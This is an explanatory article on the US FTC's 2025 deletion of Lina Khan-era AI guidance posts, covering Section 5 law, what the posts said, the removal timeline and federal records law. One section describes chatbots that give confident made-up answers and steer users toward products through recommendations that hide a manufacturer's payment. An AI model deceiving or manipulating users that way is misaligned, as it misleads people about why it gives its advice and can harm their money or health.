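# The FTC's 2025 removal of AI guidance posts published under Lina Khan

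## What were the FTC's AI posts, and what did they tell companies?

In March 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) removed four years of business guidance posts from its website, and later that year it deleted more posts about artificial intelligence. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses* reports that most of them dated from the term of the previous chair, Lina Khan, and that Wired magazine first reported both removals.

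The FTC is the federal agency that polices competition and protects consumers. Khan, its chair under President Biden, made enemies on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley by blocking large acquisitions and suing Amazon and Meta, as Rugaber (2024) reported in *Trump names Andrew Ferguson to head the Federal Trade Commission*. Donald Trump picked Andrew Ferguson, who already sat on the five-member Commission, to replace her. Ferguson became chairman on 20 January 2025 (FTC, 2025).

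### Section 5 and the weight of a blog post

Most of the agency's work on AI relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Its central sentence outlaws unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", without mentioning any technology. "Unfair" and "deceptive" have separate tests, and a practice that fails either one is illegal.

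The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement and restated it in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), announced in December 2015. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

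Neither test leads directly to a fine. When the Commission has reason to believe that a company is violating Section 5, it can issue a complaint and schedule a hearing at least thirty days later. If it then finds a violation, it orders the company to stop, and the company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Civil penalties under the section apply to violations of a final order (up to $10,000 per violation in the statute's text, before inflation adjustments) and to knowing violations of the agency's rules or of its earlier orders on unfair or deceptive practices. Congress excluded interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads a law, from the penalty for breaking rules. A blog post by FTC employees has less standing than an interpretive rule, so ignoring one does not itself break the law.

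Lawyers still read the posts closely. A commentator on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, explained that an enforcement case takes many months of investigation and negotiation, while the agency can quickly publish a blog post showing how it expects to judge a new kind of product. About a week after one of the AI posts appeared, another commentator on Mondaq, a similar site, urged marketers to take account of it.

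Staff advice can also harden into something firmer. In 2002 FTC staff issued guidance on paid advertisements that look like ordinary search results, and they updated it in 2013. Two years later the commissioners endorsed the staff's reasoning in their own policy statement and declared that failing to disclose paid results clearly is deceptive. A policy statement is still not a rule, but it carries the names of the people who vote on cases. (The statement on AI accuracy that the FTC proposed in 2026, and that Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, asked it to withdraw, is of this weightier kind.)

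The AI posts appeared on two FTC blogs, and the agency later removed them at different times. The Business Blog began in 2010 as a plain-language guide to the law for companies, and it carried a series called "AI and Your Business". The Technology Blog belonged to the Office of Technology, a group of in-house technologists that Khan and her fellow commissioners had voted to create about a year before the agency's January 2024 summit on AI (FTC, 2024). Its posts tended to be more technical, and the FTC's listing includes some on whether hashing makes data anonymous and on what cars record about their drivers. Of the four posts below, "The Luring Test" appeared on the Business Blog and the other three on the Technology Blog. Lawyers from the advertising division also helped write at least one of the technologists' posts.

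### Chatbots and unearned trust

In May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's public release, the FTC published "The Luring Test" by Michael Atleson, an attorney in its Division of Advertising Practices. The post opened with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates a man into setting it free. The blog's earlier AI posts had dealt mainly with deception, such as companies overselling AI products and fraudsters using generative tools. This one addressed unfairness and the design of AI products.

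Atleson argued that many chatbots answer confidently even when the answer is made up, and that people tend to believe them because machines seem neutral, a habit psychologists call automation bias. People may believe a chatbot more readily when its designers have it use personal pronouns and emojis. This unearned trust lets a company steer people, deliberately or not, into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or work. Atleson connected this to cases the FTC had already brought over design tricks in financial offers, in-game purchases and service cancellations. He wrote that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it leads people to act against their own goals. That standard is looser than the legal test for either unfairness or deception, and the FTC would still have to prove a material deception or a substantial injury.

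The most concrete passage is about advertising. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which air purifier would suit a small bedroom, and it recommends one brand, giving sensible-sounding reasons. The user cannot see that the manufacturer pays the chatbot's operator for the recommendation.

Deception is the easier charge. The operator left out the payment, and an omission counts as deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable user, which depends on what users expect. For search engines, the FTC had settled in 2015 that people ordinarily expect results to be based on relevance, judged impartially, and not on payment. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice plausibly expects at least as much, since the reply reads like one adviser's opinion and may not list alternatives. The payment is also material, because a user who knew about it would probably discount the advice or look elsewhere. Even if the purifier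 is good, the user is still deceived about why the chatbot recommended it.

The operator could fix this with a disclosure, but it would have to be prominent and unambiguous, so a line in the terms of service would probably not be enough. In 1967 the Commission warned that an advertisement can copy a news article so exactly that putting the word "advertisement" above it does not fix the problem. One paid sentence inside a paragraph of otherwise honest advice might pose the same problem.

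Unfairness is harder to prove on these facts. Paying a little too much for a decent purifier is not obviously a substantial injury, although small losses across millions of users might add up to one. The injury is more serious if the chatbot steers people with asthma towards a machine that makes it worse, or recommends a ruinous loan. The operator would argue that users could avoid the injury by reading reviews elsewhere, and the FTC would answer that people do not guard against a payment they have no reason to suspect. Advertising may benefit consumers by keeping the chatbot free, but the operator could presumably keep much of that revenue with a visible label, so the benefit does little to excuse hiding the payment.

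Nearly all of this analysis was already available from the statute and the 2015 statement, but Atleson applied it to chatbots. He wrote on the FTC's site that generative AI output, like search results, should distinguish organic content from paid content, and that people should know when a commercial relationship is behind an answer. His points about automation bias and anthropomorphism also gave reasons to think chatbot users are easier to mislead than people reading a page of search results. After May 2023, a company could hardly claim that nobody at the FTC had considered paid content in chatbot answers. But the duty not to mislead predated the post and did not depend on its staying online.

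Atleson ended by warning companies that were building or using generative AI to think twice about dismissing the people who worked on its ethics, because such cuts "might not be a good look" if the FTC investigated. Section 5 does not require companies to employ ethicists, but a company under investigation would want to show that it had assessed its risks. Atleson listed what FTC staff would look for, including attention to foreseeable downstream uses, training for employees and contractors, and monitoring of how people actually used the product. This is probably the part of the post that would have been hardest for a compliance officer to work out from the statute. Aspen Digital, a program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, chose the post for a "Hall of Fame" of writing about AI. It was the only winner from a government agency.

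### Thousands of complaints

Five months later, Simon Fondrie-Teitler and Amritha Jayanti, of the FTC's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology, wrote about what the public had reported about AI in the FTC's *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI* (2023). They drew on the Consumer Sentinel Network, a complaint database for law enforcement, and found thousands of concerns about AI from the previous twelve months, according to The Washington Times (2023).

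They sorted these complaints by stage in a product's life, and a summary on JD Supra preserves the details. Some complaints were about how companies build AI. People objected to companies scraping their work from the web and feared that models trained on it would later put them out of work, while others worried that companies would use recordings of their voices as training data. A second group of complaints was about AI in use. Facial recognition software failed to verify some customers, which complainants linked to poor demographic representation, and people who thought an AI had wrongly suspended their accounts could not reach a human to appeal. The rest were about criminals using AI. Phishing emails had fewer of the spelling mistakes that used to give them away, and scammers could clone a relative's voice to extort money.

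The complaint total gives some indication of how much people were thinking about AI in 2023, but very little of how often it hurt them. Yaron Dori, a lawyer who advises technology companies, pointed out that the FTC acknowledged it had not investigated whether the complaints matched real AI applications. FedScoop also did not verify the Sentinel complaints about AI companies that it later published. Someone locked out of an account usually can't tell whether an algorithm or an employee made the decision, and people who file complaints are not a representative sample of the public.

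The post also gave companies little to act on beyond a list of the areas FTC staff were examining. Khan was firmer that same week, saying that all the existing laws against deception, discrimination, collusion and unfair competition "still entirely apply" to AI.

### The case for open weights

The post of 10 July 2024, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", was closer to economic policy than to compliance advice. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. If a developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own machines and modify it. The FTC preferred the term "open-weights" to "open-source" because the older term, which comes from software, does not apply neatly to AI.

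Office of Technology staff drew on the history of open-source software to argue that published weights could encourage innovation and competition, widen consumers' choice and lower costs. They also saw a privacy benefit, because some open-weight models run directly on a person's own device and need not send data to another company's servers. The staff thought this could improve security and make the models easier to audit. The same low costs help wrongdoers, and the post warned of "spam, scams, and other harmful uses".

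*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, published that same month by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, quotes a sentence that matches the opening of the FTC post but adds needed caveats to the competition argument. The agency thought publishing weights would probably do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies able to train the most advanced models, because computing power and skilled people would stay scarce. Competition was more likely to grow among the businesses that build products on top of those models. The agency also saw a risk that open weights would make the market look crowded while a handful of firms kept control of the inputs.

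Khan addressed some of this on 25 July in a speech at Y Combinator, the San Francisco start-up incubator. Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) treated the speech as an intervention in one of the industry's main disputes. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she argued that a start-up that builds on an open model can spend its money on products instead of training, and is less exposed to an owner who suddenly raises the price of access. She cited Linux, the free operating system, as proof of what openness can do.

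Khan's three cautions were more specific than her praise. First, a company may use openness to attract developers and users, then close the system once they depend on it. She said that an FTC lawsuit accused Meta of doing something similar to developers of Facebook apps. Second, licence terms can undo much of the benefit of publishing a model if they stop developers from seriously competing. Third, criminals were already using AI to clone voices and to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. The first two are antitrust concerns about the company that releases the model. The third is about misuse, and Khan did not propose any limit on publishing weights to address it.

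That restraint appealed to TechFreedom, a technology-policy organisation that generally dislikes regulation. The group's Andy Jung spoke at the FTC's open meeting on 1 August. In *Comments of Andy Jung*, Jung (2024) called the Commission wise to "publicly celebrate, rather than stigmatize" open-weight models. He contrasted this approach with California's bill SB 1047, which he described as a plan to license such models and punish well-meaning developers when somebody else misused their work. He preferred Section 5 because its tests of deception and unfairness were already familiar and included built-in checks. His support for a post that placed almost no demands on companies shows that the Khan-era posts were not uniformly hostile to the industry.

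### "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm"

The FTC's *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025), the last of the four posts, came out on 3 January, seventeen days before Ferguson became chair. Staff from the Office of Technology and the Division of Advertising Practices wrote it and thanked Atleson among other contributors. They set aside the debate about whether AI might one day wipe out humanity as "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns" and focused on present-day surveillance, fraud, impersonation and discrimination. Like Khan, they started from the premise that existing laws contain no exemption for AI.

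The body of the post describes FTC cases and projects, which staff grouped under four pieces of advice. The advice to be honest about products included the most cases, among them Evolv Technologies, over its claims for an AI security scanner, and accessiBe, over a tool that was supposed to make websites accessible to disabled people. On privacy, staff cited the agency's complaint that Amazon kept the voice recordings of Alexa users, including children, indefinitely by default and used unlawfully retained data to improve its algorithm. On preventing fraud and abusive imagery, staff cited a new rule against impersonating businesses and governments, and a contest for ideas to detect cloned voices.

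The remaining item, on preventing harm before and after a product's release, was the broadest. The FTC had alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that falsely marked customers, particularly women and people of color, as shoplifters. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not take reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before installing it and had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards. Shoppers can do little to avoid such an injury, which is why it fits the unfairness test so well. From this one case, staff drew general advice for companies that offer AI models, which was to assess and reduce the harm others might do with a model, both before release and during use.

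Allegations against a single retailer were limited support for that. Rite Aid had used the technology on its own customers, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may never meet the people its product harms, and it was much less certain how far Section 5 makes the developer responsible for that harm. The cases about false claims gave stronger support, since a company that exaggerates what its AI can do has itself made the misleading statement. The post did not distinguish between the two kinds of case, and staff presented both as lessons for companies that did not want to become "a future FTC case study".

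## What did the FTC remove in 2025, and how did it explain the removals?

The FTC removed the four posts in two rounds. It took down "The Luring Test" in March 2025, along with everything else the Business Blog had published in the Biden years. The March removal doesn't seem to have affected the Technology Blog, where the other three posts stayed up until the FTC selected them for removal in August and September.

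### Four years of the Business Blog

Wired counted more than 300 missing posts in March. According to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*, the blog had no posts dated between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025.

The 300 posts came from a blog that dealt with every kind of compliance question, and not all of them were about AI or technology companies. Gizmodo's *Trump’s FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft* described them as critical of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and AI firms, which is true of some. One described allegations that Amazon had used videos from its Ring home cameras to train algorithms, and another covered Microsoft's alleged collection of children's data through the Xbox without their parents' consent. The blog's broader coverage included a 2021 series by Lesley Fair, its most frequent writer, for companies returning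 to the office after the pandemic, with advice on finding finance and on scams that target businesses.

The FTC evidently chose which posts to delete by date. It still lists Fair's December 2020 posts about health claims for cannabis extracts and a rule on amplifiers, but it removed what she wrote a few months later in the same style and for the same readers. The March removal is therefore very little evidence of what the FTC's leaders thought of "The Luring Test" or any other single post.

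The dates do not match Khan's term either. She became chair in June 2021, after Rebecca Slaughter, another Democrat, had run the agency as acting chair for five months. The FTC's *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company’s use of AI* (2021), an early piece of AI guidance, came out that April, under Slaughter. The gap also extends more than six weeks into Ferguson's chairmanship.

Members of Congress gave slightly different dates for the removal. Senator Elizabeth Warren and her co-signers wrote in a letter of 26 March that the FTC removed the posts the day before President Trump fired Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic commissioners (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Trump fired them on 18 March, which puts the removal on the 17th. A second letter to Trump, dated 10 April and also sent to Ferguson, gave the date as 18 March (Representative Chuy García's office, 2025).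 Both groups cited the same Wired article. As quoted by Common Dreams, Wired wrote that the posts were gone "as of Tuesday morning", the 18th, which fits either date.

One day would hardly matter, except that García and his colleagues offered the removal as an example of the harm the firings were already doing. If Warren's date is right, the removal came first and cannot have been a result of the firings. Neither letter contains evidence that the same decision lay behind both. (Slaughter's legal challenge failed on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired her without cause, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported.)

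### Three posts from the Technology Blog

In June 2025, three months after the Business Blog lost its archive, the FTC still listed "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" on its Technology Blog. That post and "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" disappeared in August, and "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" disappeared in September, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Wired reported the deletions in October. By then, old links to "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" led to an error message.

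Many similar posts stayed up, which shows that this time the FTC chose individual posts to remove. On 1 September, after the two consumer-harm posts were gone, the FTC still listed an announcement of the winners of its contest for ways to deal with AI voice cloning, and a collection of quotations about chips and cloud computing from its AI summit. In May 2026 it still had posts on its study of large AI partnerships and on surveillance pricing, which is the use of data about individual customers to set prices.

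The agency also left the wider record of Khan's term online. In August 2026, a search of the FTC site still found her official statements and a document on the agency's technology work whose title gives the dates June 2021 to January 2025, almost exactly her time as chair. If the agency had wanted to purge Khan's views on technology generally, it would presumably have removed these first.

### An out-of-office reply

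The coverage of the two removals contains no explanation from the FTC. When Gizmodo asked for one in October, it received an automatic reply from a spokesperson who was away because of the government shutdown and would respond once Congress funded the agency again. The shutdown is a fair reason for not replying that week, but it does not explain the FTC's silence in August and September, before the shutdown began. Khan's spokesperson declined to comment.

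The known accounts from inside the FTC come from current and former officials who spoke to Wired in March. Engadget reported that they asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One said that telling industry what the agency expects is in some ways the most important part of enforcement, and that the new leadership was trying to "just erase those from history". This deserves some weight as a description of how staff used the blog, since the speaker had worked there. It is much weaker evidence of motive, because none of the quoted officials claimed to have seen an order or to know who gave it.

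Another official noted that Ferguson's FTC talked a great deal about censorship by online platforms, but argued that limits on which data those companies may collect, and whether they may train AI on it, are what really affect their profits. The official voiced a suspicion, phrased as an "if", that the administration meant to ease off on data while it pursued censorship.

The FTC had a milder option, and its previous leaders had used it. Under Biden, the agency put warning labels on older guidance it no longer agreed with and left the text online, Wired reported. A label gives a company more information than a deletion does: it can read the old advice and also learn that the people now in charge reject it. After March 2025 a compliance officer could not tell whether the FTC had changed its mind about chatbot advertising or had simply swept that post away with the ones about office scams.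 (Gizmodo adds that the Biden-era leadership worried that deleting posts might break federal records law.)

### Some posts came back

At least part of the Business Blog's archive has since returned. By June 2026 the FTC was again listing a January 2025 post about its settlement with the developer of the video game *Genshin Impact* and a July 2024 post about NGL, an anonymous messaging app marketed to teenagers. The agency had accused NGL of several violations, and NGL had also made claims about AI. In early December 2026 the listing included Fair's back-to-the-office series from 2021. All of these posts fall within the gap that Engadget described. The simplest explanation is that the FTC restored them, but it is unclear when or why.

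The restoration looks far from complete. At ten posts per page, the listing appears to hold roughly 160 posts from 2021 to early 2025, across all of the agency's blogs. If that estimate is about right, at least 140 of the posts that disappeared in March are still missing. The open-weights post does not seem to have returned, since the listing does not show it next to the NGL post from the same month.

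The FTC kept adding posts to the Business Blog during 2025, many of them signed "BCP Staff", for the Bureau of Consumer Protection. In one, the FTC explained its settlement with accessiBe and reminded advertisers that they need evidence before they claim a product works. FTC staff had used the same case in the removed post "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", so that post's least controversial lesson was back on the site under Ferguson.

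Copies of the removed posts were always easy to find outside the agency. Common Dreams linked to a readable copy of "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" in the same article that reported its deletion. The April 2021 guidance on fairness appeared in Machine Learning Times, a trade publication. Law firms' summaries cover much of the rest. A company with a lawyer could reconstruct most of the FTC's AI guidance, but it would have to rely on third-party copies and summaries.

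### Did technology companies benefit?

Critics in Congress thought the removals served large technology companies. García and his colleagues pointed out that Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which they said were under FTC investigation, had together given at least $5 million towards Trump's inauguration. Warren asked in her letter whether Trump was "in favor of corporations exploiting children online", since the missing posts included advice on children's privacy law and on keeping chatbots compliant with the FTC Act. Gizmodo noted that Vice President JD Vance spoke at a conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on the day the news broke, and suggested that the deletions might be an "olive branch" to the industry.

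The donations and the conference show that the companies had an opportunity to seek the removals, but nobody has produced a request from a company or an official's account of granting one. An administration that wanted to please these companies might well start with its website, though a firm that gives a million dollars to an inauguration presumably wants something more valuable than the removal of a blog post. As Gizmodo observed, deleting the posts changed neither the agency's policies nor the settlements it had already won. Amazon's and Microsoft's legal obligations stayed the same.

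The companies benefited modestly from the removal. The posts had put accusations from long legal documents into language that a parent or a journalist could follow, and without them the Ring and Xbox allegations became harder for ordinary readers to find. The allegations stayed in the public record, however. A week after the removal, Warren's footnotes linked to FTC press releases from Khan's term about Twitter, H&R Block and others.

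Large companies probably also needed the advice least, because their lawyers had read it years before. Small firms with no compliance department lost more. Warren also touches on this in her letter, where she mentions the removal in a passage about the uncertainty businesses already faced. That complaint is better supported than the one about favours, and it applies to everything the FTC deleted in March, including the scam warnings.

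Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI fits the timing of the FTC's August and September deletions reasonably well, but its terms do not explain them. The order required agencies to review actions taken under Biden's AI order and, where necessary, suspend or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy (Holland & Knight, 2026). Biden signed his order at the end of October 2023, after the FTC had already published "The Luring Test" and, earlier that month, "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI." The other two posts came later, but "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" drew its advice from the agency's own cases and rules. At most, the new order indicated the White House's general direction on AI.

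### The puzzle of the open-weights post

In September 2025, the FTC deleted a 2024 post in which its staff had argued that companies should release their AI models openly. This was an odd choice if the aim was to bring the website into line with White House policy. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, has a section that encourages open release, and it uses the same term as the FTC's staff, "open weights".

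The other two deletions are easier to reconcile with the plan. Both posts were about harm to consumers, and the plan also called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Khan, in case they burdened AI innovation. An official who read that passage in July might reasonably have looked for posts that presented those cases as lessons for the whole industry. That search would not have turned up the open-weights post, which praised openness, contained almost no demands on companies, and had even TechFreedom's approval.

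Companies that sell access to closed models might have welcomed the removal of the old staff post, but it would have helped them little, because the White House had just supported open models in a far more prominent document. Someone at the FTC may have objected to the post's passage on spam and scams, or to Khan's promotion of its argument in the summer of 2024. The second possibility is more plausible, since an official could dislike the post's association with Khan without disagreeing with anything in it.

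Even that does not explain why some posts stayed online. In June 2026 the Technology Blog's archive still included a farewell post by Stephanie Nguyen, Khan's chief technologist, celebrating what her office had built. The posts about surveillance pricing and AI partnerships, both still online in May 2026, are even harder to explain. Ferguson, as a commissioner, had formally dissented from the staff's research summaries on surveillance pricing and dissented in part from the report on AI partnerships, so those two posts were the obvious candidates if he or his staff were removing views they disagreed with.

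## Did removing the posts break federal records law?

An unnamed FTC source told Wired that the removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act, Common Dreams reported. Gizmodo links the warning to the March removal and says the FTC may have broken these laws if it deleted the posts without trying to preserve them. Both laws probably allow an agency to take a post off its website, but the Records Act, at least, probably prohibits destroying the agency's last copy. The coverage does not establish whether the FTC destroyed its last copies or only took the posts offline.

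### Blog posts as records

Under the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, the Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in doing public business and preserves, or should preserve, as evidence of such things as its functions, policies and decisions. Under the U.S. Code (2015), the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, can determine what counts as a record, and that determination binds every federal agency. An agency therefore can't exempt its web pages by deciding that they are not records.

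The AI posts almost certainly qualify as federal records. The National Archives' *NARA Guidance on Scheduling Web Records* (2005) counts a site's content pages as web records, and the Archives' *Implications of Recent Web Technologies for NARA Web Guidance* applies the same rules to blogs. The General Services Administration's *What are web records?* notes that not everything on a government website is a web record. But a post in which FTC staff explain how they read Section 5 is good evidence of the agency's functions, and arguably of its policies.

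The 2005 guidance also classifies documents showing when staff posted, changed or removed web pages as records. If the FTC followed the guidance, it would have a log showing whether it removed the Business Blog's archive on 17 or 18 March.

### Taking a page down and destroying it

Under the Act, agencies dispose of records through records schedules. A schedule describes each type of record, sets how long the agency must keep it, and states whether the agency then destroys it or hands it to the National Archives. The Archives must approve a schedule before an agency can use it, as the FTC's inspector general reminded Khan in *Management Advisory on FTC Records Management* (Katsaros, 2022). Before approving a schedule, the Archivist considers the agency's own need for the records, the rights of people directly affected by its work, and any historical value, according to a 2026 Federal Register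 notice. The public can also comment.

Federal records law does not require a record to stay on a website. An FTC employee who unpublishes a post but leaves its text in the agency's publishing system has not disposed of the record. The National Archives' *NARA Guidance on Managing Web Records* treats revising and removing content as ordinary updates to a government site.

Removing a web page is risky because it may be the only official copy, and the 2005 guidance presumes it is when the information appears nowhere else. FTC staff probably had drafts of their posts, but the finished versions, with their dates and links, may have existed only online. The Archives advised agencies to take a snapshot each time a site changes significantly. Removing four years of posts at once is surely a significant change, but a snapshot would have preserved them only if the FTC took it beforehand.

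The best evidence that the FTC kept copies of the posts is that it later restored some of them. It could have retrieved them from a public web archive, but more likely it had its own copies. Because the FTC chose the March posts by date, it probably handled them as a batch. If so, it also has copies of the ones still missing from its site. This inference is weaker for the three Technology Blog posts, which the FTC picked out individually months later.

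The agency's general record-keeping is less reassuring. Katsaros compared 60 agencies' self-assessments for fiscal year 2020 and found the FTC ninth from the bottom, with 2.11 points out of 4 against a median of 2.89. It scored 0.40 on managing email, against a median of 3.00. Each office organized files on shared drives in its own way, which made it hard to search across the agency. An agency with these problems could lose a blog post accidentally. However, one official told Katsaros that staff were reluctant to delete old case files, some perhaps 30 years old.

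### How long the FTC had to keep them

The FTC's old records schedule, the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, dates from 2009 and covered "consumer and business education" by name. The AI posts could have fallen into either of two categories. The FTC could destroy records of its day-to-day work after three years, or later if it still needed them for reference. It had to preserve publications that documented its policy and mission as permanent records and eventually transfer them to the National Archives. "The Luring Test" fits the permanent category reasonably well.

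The choice makes little difference for the four AI posts, because the FTC removed each of them less than three years after publishing it. "The Luring Test" had been up for about 22 months, and "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" for about seven months.

By 2025 this schedule was no longer in use anyway. In May 2020 the Archives, concerned about how the FTC maintained its records, asked it to stop destroying any mission or policy records covered by the schedule. The halt was still in effect when Katsaros wrote in February 2022. By August 2023 the Archives had marked every item in the schedule inactive.

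Replacement records schedules have arrived piecemeal. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2023) makes FTC press releases permanent records. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2026), approved that July, does the same for posts on the chairman's and commissioners' official social media accounts that go beyond routine announcements. Neither covers the website's blogs. If Ferguson criticises a technology company on X, the FTC must eventually send his post to the National Archives. The status of an FTC blog post explaining a case against the same company is unclear.

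If no schedule covers the blogs, the FTC has to keep them until one does, because an agency can't destroy any record without an approved schedule. The FTC might argue that the posts fall under a General Records Schedule, a set of rules the Archives writes for types of record common across government. The 2020 letter let the FTC keep using those schedules. In 2005 the Archives acknowledged that none of them had an item designed for web records, but that guidance is now two decades old.

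### A blog post as a "data asset"

The other law the source named, the OPEN Government Data Act, fits this case much less well. Congress passed it to make agencies publish their data in formats that computers can process. The Act defines data broadly, as recorded information in any form. But its main duties concern a "data asset", meaning a collection of data elements or data sets that may be grouped together, and an essay about chatbots is not one in any ordinary sense.

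The OPEN Government Data Act mainly requires an agency to keep an inventory of its data assets and to publish the public ones in open formats. It contains no general ban on removing prose from a website. A lawyer could argue that the whole Business Blog was a data asset because it held hundreds of entries, each with a date, an author and a topic, but that would be unlikely to establish a violation. The complaints that FTC staff summarized in "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" look much more like a data asset, and nothing suggests that the agency deleted them when it removed the post.

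### The doctors who sued over missing web pages

The Paperwork Reduction Act offers a more promising argument that the removals were illegal, although the source did not mention it. The Act, known mostly for limiting government forms, also requires agencies to give adequate notice when they start, substantially change or end a "significant" information product for the public. It covers the FTC by name. It does not define "significant", but four years of a compliance blog could plausibly qualify, more so than a single post on the Technology Blog. Common Dreams and Gizmodo do not mention any notice before either removal.

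A lawsuit over health information tested a similar claim in 2025. In January the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, told agencies to take down pages "promoting gender ideology" within 48 hours. Agencies removed pages including ones about HIV, tuberculosis and teenage depression, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Court finds HHS wrongly scrubbed agency webpages*. Doctors for America, a nonprofit group of physicians and trainees, sued on 4 February.

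The group relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge final agency actions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, the group accused OPM of exceeding its authority and the health agencies of removing pages arbitrarily. It also accused the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), of violating the Paperwork Reduction Act. In the *Reply in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that the health agencies had never explained why they did not comply with that act.

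The government argued in the *Defendants Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that there was no final agency action to challenge, since HHS did not issue "orders" when it maintained its own websites. That argument, which would have protected almost any deletion from a government site, failed. Judge John Bates ordered the pages temporarily restored on 11 February. In July he ruled almost entirely for the plaintiffs and criticised the "slapdash" way the government had made the removals, as Law&Crime reported. He also vacated the OPM and HHS policies behind the removals, according to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the doctors.

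Some of this would help someone suing the FTC. The health agencies lost even though they could point to an executive order. The FTC has given no comparable public explanation for its removals, and a court is unlikely to find an unexplained decision well reasoned. Arguing that staff guidance binds nobody would not be a complete defense, since a web page about HIV does not bind doctors either.

Other parts of the case would be harder to repeat. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the doctors argued that they regularly used the missing pages to treat patients and do research. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies' Webpages, Data* (2025) reports that the judge found they had proved harm from the loss of certain pages. A small company could perhaps show that it used "The Luring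 Test" to check its chatbot and then had to pay a lawyer for the same advice. But free copies were available elsewhere, and it is hard to imagine who suffered comparable harm from losing the open-weights post.

Bates (2025) also limited the remedy, ordering the agencies to restore only pages that the plaintiffs had identified and that the agencies had removed because of the OPM memo or the HHS guidance. Nobody has produced an equivalent FTC memo, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the deletion was itself a final agency action. Another judge could also disagree with Bates, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. A business that sued over the March removal and could name the posts it used would have a reasonable argument, but it could still lose.

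### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to put some documents online even if no one requests them. These include statements of policy and interpretations that the agency "has adopted" and has not published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The AI posts interpret Section 5, but it is unclear whether the FTC adopted them, because its employees wrote them and the commissioners did not vote on them. If the commissioners had endorsed a post, as they did with the staff's advice on search advertising in 2015, the FTC would have had much more trouble justifying its removal.

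FOIA requests might work better. If an agency has released a record in response to a request, and people have asked for that record three or more times, the agency must post it online. Three requesters could, in principle, get "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" back onto the FTC's website, though perhaps only in its electronic reading room. According to the FTC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), some older public records may not be on its website, but anyone can ask the agency's reading room for a copy. A request would also make the FTC search for the posts, which would be an easy way to find out whether it still has them.

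### Who can enforce the Records Act

A member of the public who believes the FTC destroyed its posts cannot simply sue under the Federal Records Act. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Act gives private parties no right to sue for the return of records that an official has wrongly removed. Congress left the recovery of records to the agency's head and the Archivist, who can ask the Attorney General to sue.

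In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), a federal appeals court held that private plaintiffs can challenge an agency's record-keeping rules as inadequate, and can sue if the agency's head or the Archivist fails to act on unlawful destruction. But they cannot sue directly to stop an official from destroying records in breach of the rules. For the FTC posts, a plaintiff would first need evidence that records were destroyed, which an error message on a website does not provide.

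Most complaints go to the National Archives. Its *Unauthorized Dispositions* explains that agencies must report unlawful destruction to the Archivist, and that the Archives also accepts tips from journalists and private citizens. The Archives takes online material seriously. Its public list of cases, *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records*, includes the deleted Twitter account of a former Food and Drug Administration commissioner, an allegation the Archives marked "founded" after more than two years. On 14 March 2025, just before the FTC emptied its Business Blog, the Archives opened a case on the removal of the website of USAID, the foreign aid agency, after a complaint from the watchdog group American Oversight.

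The October 2025 articles in Common Dreams and Gizmodo don't mention a lawsuit, an inspector general's review, a FOIA request or an Archives case about the FTC posts. This is weak evidence that there was none, since any of these could begin without publicity.

### Warning labels and deleted files

The Biden-era practice of labelling old guidance avoided nearly all of these problems. If the FTC adds a warning to a post and leaves it up, the record survives, the FTC does not end an information product, and nobody needs to file a request to read it. Still, the law may not have required labels. An agency may use them because that choice is easier to defend, and the FTC could also have met its duties under the Records Act by saving the posts properly before it took them down.

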